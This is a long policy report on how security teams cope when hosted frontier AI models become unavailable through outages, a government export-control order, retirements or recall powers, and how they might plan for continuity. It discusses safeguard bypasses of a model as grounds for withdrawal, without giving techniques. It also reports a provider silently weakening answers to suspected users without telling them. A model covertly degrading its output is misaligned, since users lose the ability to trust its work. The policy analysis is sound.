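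CISA extended the contract on the night of the 15th, and a spokesperson confirmed this the next day, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025) reported that the $57.8 million contract already included an option to continue until March 2026. That supports *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, in which CISA's Hartman blamed a "contract administration issue" and denied any shortage of money. But Pete Allor, a member of the CVE board, later said the programme had been competing for whatever was left over in CISA's budget, so MITRE had good reason to worry. Users of the catalogue had no way to tell whether the extension was just late or the programme was really closing.

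Several organisations began building alternatives. Within a day, board members announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to take over the work, though its website at first contained only the press release. VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers so it could keep assigning them if the system faltered, and ENISA developed its own identification scheme, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). These are useful backups, but a catalogue is valuable because everyone uses the same one. If two bodies number the same flaw differently, someone has to match the records before a scanner or a patch list can use both.

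By March 2026, the CVE programme appeared to have a protected place in CISA's budget, and the CVE Foundation was reconsidering its plans. MITRE still would not show the contract to the board member who had repeatedly asked for it. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to write CISA's responsibility for the programme into law through the annual defence bill. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported officials' concern that fixed rules would make the programme less adaptable. In September, CISA published a plan to improve the quality of the programme's records as their number surged. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported that experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to measure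 progress.

Security teams worldwide use the catalogue, and it came within a day of stopping without anyone having decided to stop it. Because it never stopped, the episode can't show how much harm a stoppage would do.

### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

The US National Vulnerability Database slowed down and has not caught up. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs it, used to "enrich" every CVE record with details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Security tools use those lists to identify which of a company's machines have a flaw. Without a list, a public record may not trigger an alert.

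A large backlog built up from early 2024, when NIST cut back its analysis. In 2025 NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year (NIST, 2026). This didn't keep pace with submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were running almost a third higher again in early 2026. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

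Since 15 April 2026, NIST has enriched only vulnerability records that meet its priority criteria. It moved the backlog from before March into a "Not Scheduled" category, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) called the change a defeat, which seems fair because NIST had aimed to analyse every record. However, the damage is smaller than the backlog suggests, because NIST has always prioritised flaws that attackers are known to be using, and none of those were in the backlog.

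An open-source project that loses its model for three weeks could end up with a permanent backlog too, if reports are already arriving about as fast as it can handle them.

The two losses could also coincide. A model can work out which products a flaw affects when the database doesn't list them, so security teams may have come to rely on one for this since April. If they lose the model, they can't fall back on the database, because it has already stopped doing this work.

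### How often hosted models fail

Most interruptions to AI services are short. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers every status report that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI published up to August 2024. The median incident took about an hour to resolve, and more than 90% ended within ten hours. Incidents were also frequent, with Claude's chat service typically having a new one less than two days after the last. Only about 6% of the reports included a post-mortem, so customers rarely learned what had gone wrong.

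Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, provides newer data from a registry of outages at 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026. The most relevant entries are 709 disruptions, each lasting one to 24 hours, that affected developers using models from 17 companies. Anthropic had 303 of these, averaging 2.8 hours, and OpenAI had 175, averaging 5.1 hours. A developer relying on Anthropic could therefore expect a disruption of this length somewhere in Anthropic's services about every two days, though a single incident often affects only some models or customers.

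The providers' own figures look much better. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected the figures below in early September 2026, each covering the previous 90 days.

| Service | Reported availability | Downtime implied |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
| OpenAI's developer interfaces | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
| Codex | 100% | None |
| Claude's website | 99.4% | 13 hours |
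| Claude's developer interface | 99.5% | 10.8 hours |
| Claude Code | 99.44% | 12.1 hours |

Wu's registry implies that some part of Anthropic's developer services had problems up to 5% of the time, ten times the downtime Anthropic reports for its developer interface. The two figures cover different periods, but the difference in method probably explains more of the gap. The reported figures average across models and types of customer, and OpenAI gives an outage that affects only some users 30% of the weight of a full one. Even so, the perfect score for Codex is hard to believe, since OpenAI had logged an outage in four of its components the day before Notebookcheck looked. A security team could better estimate how often its own work will stop by recording its own failed requests.

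The causes are harder to establish because vendors leave them out of 95% of their reports. Among the disruptions in Wu's registry with a known cause, 27% came from the cloud company hosting the model, 20% from a change the provider had made and 19% from too much demand, but this group is small and may be unusual. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which used Microsoft's internal records, also found infrastructure to be the main cause.

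### Whether providers fail together

Services from the same provider often fail together. In Chu and colleagues' data, when one of Anthropic's services had an outage, each of the others had more than an 80% chance of having one on the same day. A team that uses one Claude model as the fallback for another has little protection against this kind of failure.

Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different providers and concluded that customers could use one as a backup for another. Their data contain weak evidence against this: ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude did, compared with about three expected by chance. But the numbers are tiny, and both services fail mostly on weekdays, which explains part of the difference. Wu's registry supports the original conclusion. Its disruptions covered 2,215 separate hours, slightly fewer than the roughly 2,250 to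 2,400 expected if they had fallen at random, and some of that small extra overlap comes from incidents at a single provider.

Providers occasionally fail at the same time. Ticong (2026) calculated in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, all had problems at once for 93 minutes on 3 September 2026. Anthropic first reported errors in Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. Anthropic's final list of affected models also included Opus 4.8, which had stood in for Fable 5 in June.

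Nobody has established a common cause. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", evidently other companies running work there, which it did not name. Many reports pointed to a failure in one Azure region, though Notebookcheck found no such incident in Microsoft's records. Three independent faults on one morning would be unlikely, but with hundreds of incidents a year, some can be expected to coincide. Customers can't determine in advance whether providers share infrastructure, because providers don't publish full lists of whose machines their models run on.

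### Whether users crowd onto rivals

If a popular model becomes unavailable, its users might overload the model they switch to. The best evidence of overload after a failure comes from users returning to the same service. On 29 May 2026, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which lets Azure customers use OpenAI's models, failed worldwide for over seven hours, according to Pingoru's *Azure Status Alert* (2026). The service began to recover after three hours but then failed again because customers' programs overwhelmed it by repeating their failed requests. Engineers ended the problem by moving the source of the repeated requests to a separate set of machines. AWS's launch system had failed in much the same way.

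The September outages are a better test of whether users of a failed service crowd its rivals, and they suggest the crowding was mild. OpenAI's trouble began 77 minutes after Anthropic's, which would fit a rush of Claude users, but OpenAI blamed a routing error. Google's Gemini was the only one of the four big services still officially working. It drew about 500 complaints on the outage-tracking site Downdetector, compared with more than 35,000 for ChatGPT, so it seems to have coped with any extra users.

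Few users may have switched in so short a time, and Wu's main study suggests this was true of software developers. It follows nearly 9,000 accounts on Ethereum, a public blockchain, whose owners run automated trading programs. The blockchain records every new program and every trade, so Wu could measure how AI outages affected each. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell by about a third (margin of error 8% to 51%). It was down by a similar amount two days later, and over four days the drop was about 15%. Programs already running kept trading as usual, and releases of other kinds of software did not fall.

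These traders lose money when they are slow, so they had a strong reason to switch to another model, but evidently many did not switch in time. Security teams may be better prepared, or they may find switching harder because a rival model's safeguards block their work. This is the most direct measurement available of AI outages delaying finished code, though the blockchain can't show who switched, and traders are an odd stand-in for people who repair software. Customer-support staff seem to cope better. Wu cites work by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) in which support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace while it was down.

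A withdrawal lasting weeks would give many more people time to switch to another model. Security teams might then be short of approvals rather than computing power, because vetting for the most useful cyber models already takes longer than planned.

### Outages and legal orders

Waiting is usually sensible in an outage because most end within three hours, often before a team could move a complicated job to another model. But in Chu and colleagues' data, about four-fifths of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents that lasted more than ten hours also lasted more than a day. There were only a few dozen of these, and some were minor faults that nobody hurried to fix. Still, a team that has waited ten hours has little reason to expect the model back that day.

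No record like the outage data exists for government orders. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 456 hours, which its users could not have predicted from that data. In an outage, the provider's engineers can find and fix the fault, and they want the service back as much as the customers do. Under the June order, the models still worked, and officials decided when they could return.

An outage can cut off more than the June order did. It can take down a provider's older models along with the newest and block a team from its saved sessions. Anthropic's customers kept their accounts and Opus 4.8 throughout June.

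The near-lapse of the CVE contract is more like the June order, because MITRE's staff couldn't have fixed the problem themselves either. In both cases, the government could end the problem with a letter. It did so within hours in April 2025, because no one in the government seems to have wanted the catalogue to stop. In June 2026, officials had stopped the models deliberately and wanted changes before they would sign.

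## Contracts, retirement policies and laws on notice

AI providers usually promise between two weeks' and six months' notice before they retire a model. Those promises didn't apply in June 2026, because they cover retirements, not suspensions under a government order. They are also least certain for the strongest cyber models, which providers offer only to vetted users.

### What providers promise

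The table compares the terms in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Microsoft's *Model retirements*. The first two Microsoft entries come from the July 2025 version, which may be out of date.

| Provider | Notice for generally available models | Preview models | Faster withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days, if publicly released | No separate rule | No stated exception |
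| OpenAI | At least 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants | As little as 2 weeks | For safety or compliance, with as much notice as "reasonably possible" |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days | Earliest retirement 90 to 120 days after launch | "Emergency retirement" for security or compliance problems |

Google's terms are more scattered. Google Cloud's *Model versions* lists a retirement date for each stable model. On 15 June 2026, Google announced that it would shut down its Imagen 4 image models in 63 days, according to a copy of its changelog at Tech Dev Notes (2026).

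Anthropic's minimum notice of 60 days is enough to finish a repair under its own 30- and 45-day disclosure deadlines, but not under the usual 90-day one. Anthropic gave 60 to 62 days' notice for each retirement it announced in 2026, whereas it gave users of Claude 2 six months in 2025.

Anthropic promises 60 days' notice only for "publicly released models", which may leave out the Mythos models. It lists Mythos 5 as available until at least 9 June 2027, but calls its retirement dates tentative. It deprecated Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026, meaning it no longer recommended the model and planned to retire it, but it has not yet set a date. Three days later, Glasswing partners fell back on Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had switched it off as soon as Mythos 5 was ready, those partners would have had only the weaker Opus models.

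OpenAI's cyber models are in a similar position. Approved defenders use them through Daybreak, which has had two access tiers since August, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. OpenAI promises three months' notice before retiring specialised variants, but the examples it gives are chat, programming and research models. Daybreak customers can reasonably hope for the same notice, but they can't be sure of it.

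Preview models are even riskier. ModelsLab's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview Deprecated March 9* reports that Google gave developers 11 days to leave that model, although its documentation promised at least two weeks. ModelsLab sells AI services to developers, so it has an interest in making Google look unreliable. The article also reports that a model name ending in "latest" began pointing to the newer model three days before the shutdown. A team using such a name can change models halfway through testing a patch without noticing.

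The notice a team gets also depends on how it accesses the model. In January, OpenAI (2026) gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice that it was retiring GPT-4o, but left the model available to developers. Before retiring a model, Anthropic emails customers who use its developer platform, but tells those who use the model through a cloud company to check the dates themselves. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for models on Bedrock.

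Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available by request on its developer platform after retiring it, and OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. A team with a long repair under way could ask for similar access, but neither company guarantees it.

### What customers can claim

Vetted customers have the strongest tools, but their access is easier to end than an ordinary customer's because Anthropic can withdraw it at any time over activity that breaks its policies. This is understandable, since the same access would be very useful to an attacker.

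When a government orders the shutdown, customers usually have no claim against the provider, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Commercial contracts commonly excuse a supplier that stops because the law forbids it to continue. They add that companies' usual supplier checks had overlooked this risk because those checks cover failures that the supplier can fix.

An order can create work for customers. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might itself break export rules if its internal tools passed a foreign employee's requests to a controlled model. A security company with an international team would have to find every script and product that called the model while also looking for a replacement.

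### The letter of 12 June

The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Officials can send such a letter without inviting comments first or publishing it. They have used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

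The June letter was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Formally, it imposed a licence requirement, not a ban. Anthropic could have applied for licences to serve foreign users, but it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, customers had only Anthropic's summary of it.

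Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Commerce cited. One lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither obliged Commerce to warn Anthropic's customers or exempt defensive work.

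The second letter, on 26 June, included the first exemption for defenders. It covered foreign employees of both Anthropic and the approved partners, so an approved American company could let its foreign engineers use Mythos 5.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Suppose a Brazilian engineer on a work visa in Texas asks Fable 5 to review a patch. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to her in Texas counts as exporting it to Brazil. But she receives only the review, and the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers.

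Commerce's past positions suggest that remote access to a model is not an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside the controls if the user received no technology or source code. In 2016, it explained that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a comparison with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read. It excludes object code, which computers run, even though skilled people can work backwards from it to source code.

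Commerce may argue that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But if object code doesn't count as a controlled release even though someone could reconstruct source code from it, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every answer from Fable 5 a controlled release.

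*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers a more promising argument for the government. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled. An answer containing a working exploit might therefore be controlled technology, whether or not the model itself is controlled, though a review of a patch would be unlikely to qualify. To justify cutting off all foreign use on this theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards failed to stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

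Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for acting first. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a cautious official stops a possible export before settling the technical merits. That is a reasonable defence of the order's speed, but it doesn't explain the order's breadth. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person worldwide, a scope Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

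No court has ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. It claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 and asked the court to cancel the order, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, which represented the company.

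Under the existing rules, the critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary use, but that would be little help to a team in the middle of a repair. Legion sued 11 days into the shutdown, and Fable 5 was back eight days later. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts export-control decisions from the statute people usually rely on to challenge federal agencies, so a customer has to show something harder, such as that Commerce exceeded its powers.

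Congress could settle the question in the government's favour. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Those who share the critics' reading point out that the bill would be unnecessary if Commerce already had this power.

### Recall powers in the EU AI Act

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026.

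The provider gets protections that Anthropic lacked in June. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply, and the provider can take it to the EU's courts. In an emergency, the Commission may act first, but must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards.

The provider's customers have no equivalent right to a warning, and the Act contains no exemption for defenders. If the provider told defenders about the hearing period, they could use those ten working days to copy their records and hand over their open repairs. But the provider might prefer not to tell them if it hoped to persuade the Commission against a recall.

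### The American review framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review of new frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing. A company can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with trusted partners, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

Companies have had good reason to cooperate. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group in June and got approval for a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of export controls makes the scheme voluntary in name only. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

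Delaying a new model is less disruptive than recalling one. OpenAI's customers waited longer than planned for GPT-5.6, but nobody was partway through a repair that relied on it. It is therefore better for a government to raise its objections in a review before release.

Passing the review doesn't protect a model from recall. Anthropic gave officials a preview of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before releasing them. According to the think tank CEPA, the government cleared a model before launch and then disabled it within 24 hours of a company's complaint. Officials can fairly reply that a flaw in the safeguards may come to light only after release, but that means customers can't treat a completed review as a sign that they will keep access to the model.

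The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and declined to publish it, so defenders can't look up what notice or appeal it offers, if any. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had seen it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). That month the White House and leading AI companies also released a voluntary commitment on frontier models. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it a path towards self-regulation, but customers can't enforce it because it is voluntary and they aren't parties to it.

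### Bills before Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would also create a regulator within the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The other two are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

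None of the three is law yet, so they don't entitle defenders to anything. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would probably disrupt repairs least, for the same reason a delayed launch would. A power to block models already in use would need more safeguards.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overrule him. Those limits would make an arbitrary order less likely, but they would do little to help a security team immediately after a justified order. To help that team, a law would have to give customers a few days to retrieve their work or let vetted defenders keep using the model while officials investigated, and the Center's list includes neither provision.

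### The Pentagon's longer goodbye

The government had already shown that it could end its own use of Claude more gradually. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He said the company would keep serving the department for up to six months while the department moved to another supplier. He also told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic immediately, so the transition period applied only to the department.

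Six months was only a maximum, but it was far more than Anthropic's other customers got in June. In February the department was the customer and could judge how long its own staff needed, whereas in June officials were cutting off other people's work. The officials were also worried about what users might do with the models, which made a long transition harder to justify than in a dispute over contract terms.

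The two episodes also differed in how openly the government acted and what Anthropic could do about it. Hegseth announced his decision publicly, and Anthropic was still contesting it in court when the June letter arrived. Although the February designation came with more notice, Rozenshtein considered it legally dubious and the June order at least plausible.

| Power | Notice to users | Reasons | Appeal | Exemption for defenders |
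|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce letter, June 2026 | None | Brief, in a private letter | Courts, on narrow grounds | Approved US partners, after two weeks |
| EU AI Act | None required | Given to the provider | EU courts, for the provider | None |
| US review framework | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Pentagon removal, February 2026 | Up to six months for the department | Announced publicly | Anthropic sued | Not applicable |

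### A score for deciding when to withdraw

The scale that Anthropic and its partners began drafting after the June order could help officials decide when a bypass of a model's safeguards justifies withdrawing the model. Two of its four criteria, capability gain and breadth, measure what an attacker would get. The other two, ease of weaponisation and discoverability, measure how soon the bypass could cause harm.

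Anthropic's June proposal included no formula for combining the criteria, and simply adding them would work badly. In this invented example, each criterion has a score from 0 to 3.

| Bypass | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known trick for a task that weaker models also do | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A little-known, laborious route to many new kinds of attack | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

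In the first case, withdrawing the model would achieve nothing because attackers could do the same thing with another model. In the second case, withdrawal might prevent a disaster if the technique spread, though the provider may have time to fix the safeguards quietly. Capability gain should therefore be a condition for withdrawal, not just one of four numbers.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that the Amazon finding would not have met that condition, since even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model could produce the one exploit demonstration in the report. But David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Both sides could use the same score sheet and still disagree, so it matters who does the scoring. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards, would be a more credible judge than Anthropic or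 a competitor.

Even an agreed score would measure only the danger of leaving a model on. It would not measure what defenders lose when the model is turned off, or show whether a narrower step, such as June's new classifier, would be enough. A low score is a good reason not to withdraw a model, but if the score is high, officials still have to compare a shutdown with the alternatives.

It also would not cover every reason for a withdrawal. Ferren reports in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that the White House was also worried because unauthorised people had reached restricted models. Someone using a stolen account for Mythos 5 does not need a bypass. In that case, closing the account and checking the others would be a better remedy, and legitimate defenders would barely notice.

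### When a laboratory decides for itself

A provider can also limit a model without retiring it, and the notice periods don't cover that. On 11 June, the day before the government's order, Anthropic apologised for silently limiting Fable 5's answers to users it suspected of trying to copy its technology. Security teams were not the target, but a team that received a deliberately weakened answer without being told could mistake it for the model's best work and might ship a poor patch. A visible refusal is less harmful because the team knows to look elsewhere.

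Laboratories may also choose not to release their best models. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

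Withholding a new model disrupts defenders less than recalling one they already use, because none of their work depends on it yet. However, a developer can do so without a government order, and customers have nothing to appeal. Withholding a new model could also keep existing ones available longer, since Anthropic retires old models to free computing capacity for their successors.

UK AISI estimated that in July, open-weight models were four to seven months behind hosted ones on cyber tasks. If laboratories released nothing stronger for half a year and open-weight models kept improving at the same pace, the risk to defenders would grow slowly, and by the end attackers might be able to download models about as good as the ones most defenders rent. A laboratory could reduce this risk by giving new models to vetted defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. But those defenders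 would then depend on the kind of access that providers can end most easily.

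## Continuity plans and evidence that organisations are prepared

Contracts and current laws guarantee users of the strongest cyber models little notice before they lose access, so a security team has to prepare while it still has a model to use. Nobody appears to have tested a complete plan. Some evidence supports ranking unfinished repairs and having several people who can work on the same code. Keeping independent records and rehearsing the loss are sensible, but nobody seems to have measured how much they help.

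### Records outside the provider's system

A team should be able to continue any repair from its own files. For each open flaw, those files should record the affected versions, an input that triggers the flaw, the latest draft fix, the test results, and which approaches failed and why. They should also record the disclosure deadline, the next step and who is responsible for it. The prompts are worth keeping too, although another model may respond to them differently.

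The easiest way to keep these files current is to have the model write to the team's own issue tracker as it works, since a nightly copy can miss a whole day of an agent's progress. To test the files, the team can give one to an engineer who has never seen the flaw and ask them to continue the work. The team should tightly limit access to the tracker, because a list of confirmed, unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers.

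People should check what the model writes before relying on it. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of AI in open-source bug reporting, found that maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers (test cases meant to trigger a bug), compared with 5.1% of other reproducers. If a team discovers a bad reproducer only after losing access to the model, an engineer has to work out by hand whether the flaw is real.

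After the June shutdown, Vidoc Security's *The Fable 5 Shutdown Is an AI Cyberdefense Warning* advised teams to ask whether they own the steps that check and rank a model's findings, or whether a vendor's product does this without showing them how. Vidoc sells a product that finds and fixes flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The question is still useful, because a team that can't see how a product ranked flaws will have to rank them again when the product stops working.

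### What to fix first, and who can fix it

When repairs slow down, the order in which a team does them matters more. The team should rank flaws by both deadline and exposure, meaning how easily attackers can reach a flaw and what they would gain. A moderate flaw whose details become public tomorrow may need fixing before a critical one with two months left.

The best evidence on ranking repairs comes from *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (Stucke, 2026), which analysed repair records from several software organisations. At Apache, which hosts many open-source projects, an item's severity barely predicted how quickly people fixed it. Stucke estimated that working on the most severe items first, with no extra staff, would shorten the time critical items stay open by 227 days at Apache and 59 days at Mozilla. In another model, reserving about a quarter of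 Apache's capacity for critical work cut the average time from 265 days to about 138. These estimates come from past records rather than trials, and less urgent items would have to wait longer.

Stucke also modelled what would happen if people with suitable expertise could take over critical work from its usual owners. The share of critical work that five organisations could complete rose by 0 to 85 percentage points. Reassigning work helps little if no other engineers know the code, if those who do are already busy, or if the usual owners have enough capacity anyway.

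A continuity plan should name an owner and a deputy for each part of the software, and the organisation should check that the deputy has time to help. The owner and deputy should both occasionally fix something in their part without AI, since people can lose skills they stop using.

### A fallback the team has already used

A team can judge a fallback model better by testing it on the team's own work than by relying on a published score. The team could take a dozen finished repairs, give the model the files from halfway through each one, and count how many it completes correctly. The test should also include records from a real attack, because Hugging Face's responders learned only during an incident that hosted models would refuse to analyse their attack records.

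The team should then switch off its main model for a day without warning the engineers. This would expose missing passwords, automated jobs that accept only one provider's model, and some of the hidden dependencies that made other backups fail. No security team seems to have published the results of such a rehearsal. However, Bain & Company reports a 2026 survey by Zapier, which sells software for connecting applications, in which 58% of executives who had tried to move to another AI vendor said the move failed or took far more effort than expected.

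Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that organisations have at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries that produce frontier models, plus an open-weight model as a fallback. They want organisations to store that model's files themselves and have enough computing power to run it, because a download site or hosting service can also close. For work critical to security, they recommend regularly testing the switch to a model hosted in the organisation's own country.

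Only the United States and China now produce frontier models on a large scale, so literally following the advice to use suppliers from different countries would mean using a Chinese hosted service. Many Western companies would not, or could not, send such a service details of unfixed flaws. Running a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines would give them much of the same independence without sending those details abroad. Two American suppliers would have been enough in June, when the order named only Anthropic, but they would not be enough if an order covered both.

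Cost is the most obvious objection. Most companies can afford a second subscription, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country would need tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to run such models for its government and critical infrastructure. They suggest that small states share the cost. Small software companies could also share the cost, or choose a smaller model that they can afford to run.

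A fallback will usually be weaker too. Woodward and Rogoyski call one that trails the frontier "a floor, not parity", but think it is good enough for much defensive work, including sorting logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches matter most. That seems right for routine repairs, but for the hardest flaws the plan should rely on a person who knows the code.

An organisation that runs a model itself also has to secure it. An intruder who reached it would have a capable hacking tool inside the network, with no provider watching for misuse, and could remove its safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski advise giving AI agents narrow permissions that staff can revoke, separating them from other systems, and monitoring them closely enough to notice one that is out of control. As Commey points out, nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Both defenders and attackers can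 therefore keep using it after a withdrawal.

Governments may also restrict the open-weight models that teams keep as a fallback. In July 2026, after reports that the United States was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, a group representing 179 founders and companies wrote to officials to defend access to those models. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued publicly that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Many of these companies build on open models or sell the hardware and services for running them. China could also stop its companies from releasing future models. Storing a lawfully obtained copy protects a team if a download site closes, but not if a law forbids using the model.

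### One team's first month

Suppose three engineers at a company that makes hospital appointment software use a frontier model to repair flaws. The provider withdraws the model on a Friday evening but leaves the company's account open. The team then has to repair the remaining 18 flaws by hand.

| State of the repair | Flaws | Work left on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix tested and awaiting release | 3 | None | 0 days |
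| Draft fix, testing unfinished | 4 | 2 days | 8 days |
| Flaw confirmed, no fix | 6 | 5 days | 30 days |
| Report not yet checked | 5 | 1 day | 5 days |

The 43 days of work would take three people almost three weeks. Four of the six confirmed flaws without a fix have disclosure deadlines in two weeks.

On the first day, the engineer on call pauses the automated jobs so that a fallback model can't finish half-written patches without anyone noticing. They copy any missing records out of the provider's tools and note the last step a person checked in each repair. They then check whether attackers are using any of the 18 flaws. If so, customers need protection that night, which might mean switching off the affected feature, blocking the requests that trigger the flaw, or allowing connections only from hospital networks.

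These protections are stopgaps. *SoK* rates the evidence for reducing the code that attackers can reach as moderate, partly because removing unneeded features from operating-system kernels cut the exposed code by 50% to 85%. It rates the evidence for isolating systems that can't get patches as weak, because that evidence is official advice with no measured result. None of the studies it reviewed tested a protection against attackers using AI, or as an emergency replacement for a late patch. Attackers also learn where to look from a public warning to switch off a feature, so the company may prefer to warn its customers privately.

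Before sending unfinished repairs to another provider's model, the team has to check that its agreements allow this. A contract with a hospital or an arrangement with the person who reported a flaw may restrict who can see the details. The team can settle this much more easily before it loses access to its usual model than afterwards.

In the first week, the engineers finish the four draft fixes and check the five new reports, which takes 13 of their 15 working days. Checking the reports early is worthwhile because one could be more dangerous than anything already on the list. Two turn out to be real, which adds 10 days of work.

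By the second Friday, the team will have had 17 days to spend on the six confirmed flaws, enough to fix three of the four that are due. If it divided those days equally among all six, it would finish none. It therefore works on the most urgent flaws and asks for more time on one.

The team should make that request in the first week, while the reporter can still change plans. It should explain what it has finished, what protects users in the meantime and when it expects to ship the fix. Here, the team would finish the remaining three days of work by the following Wednesday, so it doesn't need an extra month.

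Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress and asks for it. Anthropic can also change a deadline because of events beyond its reasonable control, which would presumably include another government order. The new policy's 30- and 45-day deadlines apply to flaws reported from 1 January 2027, while earlier reports keep the 90-day deadline. If attackers are already using a flaw, the new target is seven days, which can be extended by up to seven more.

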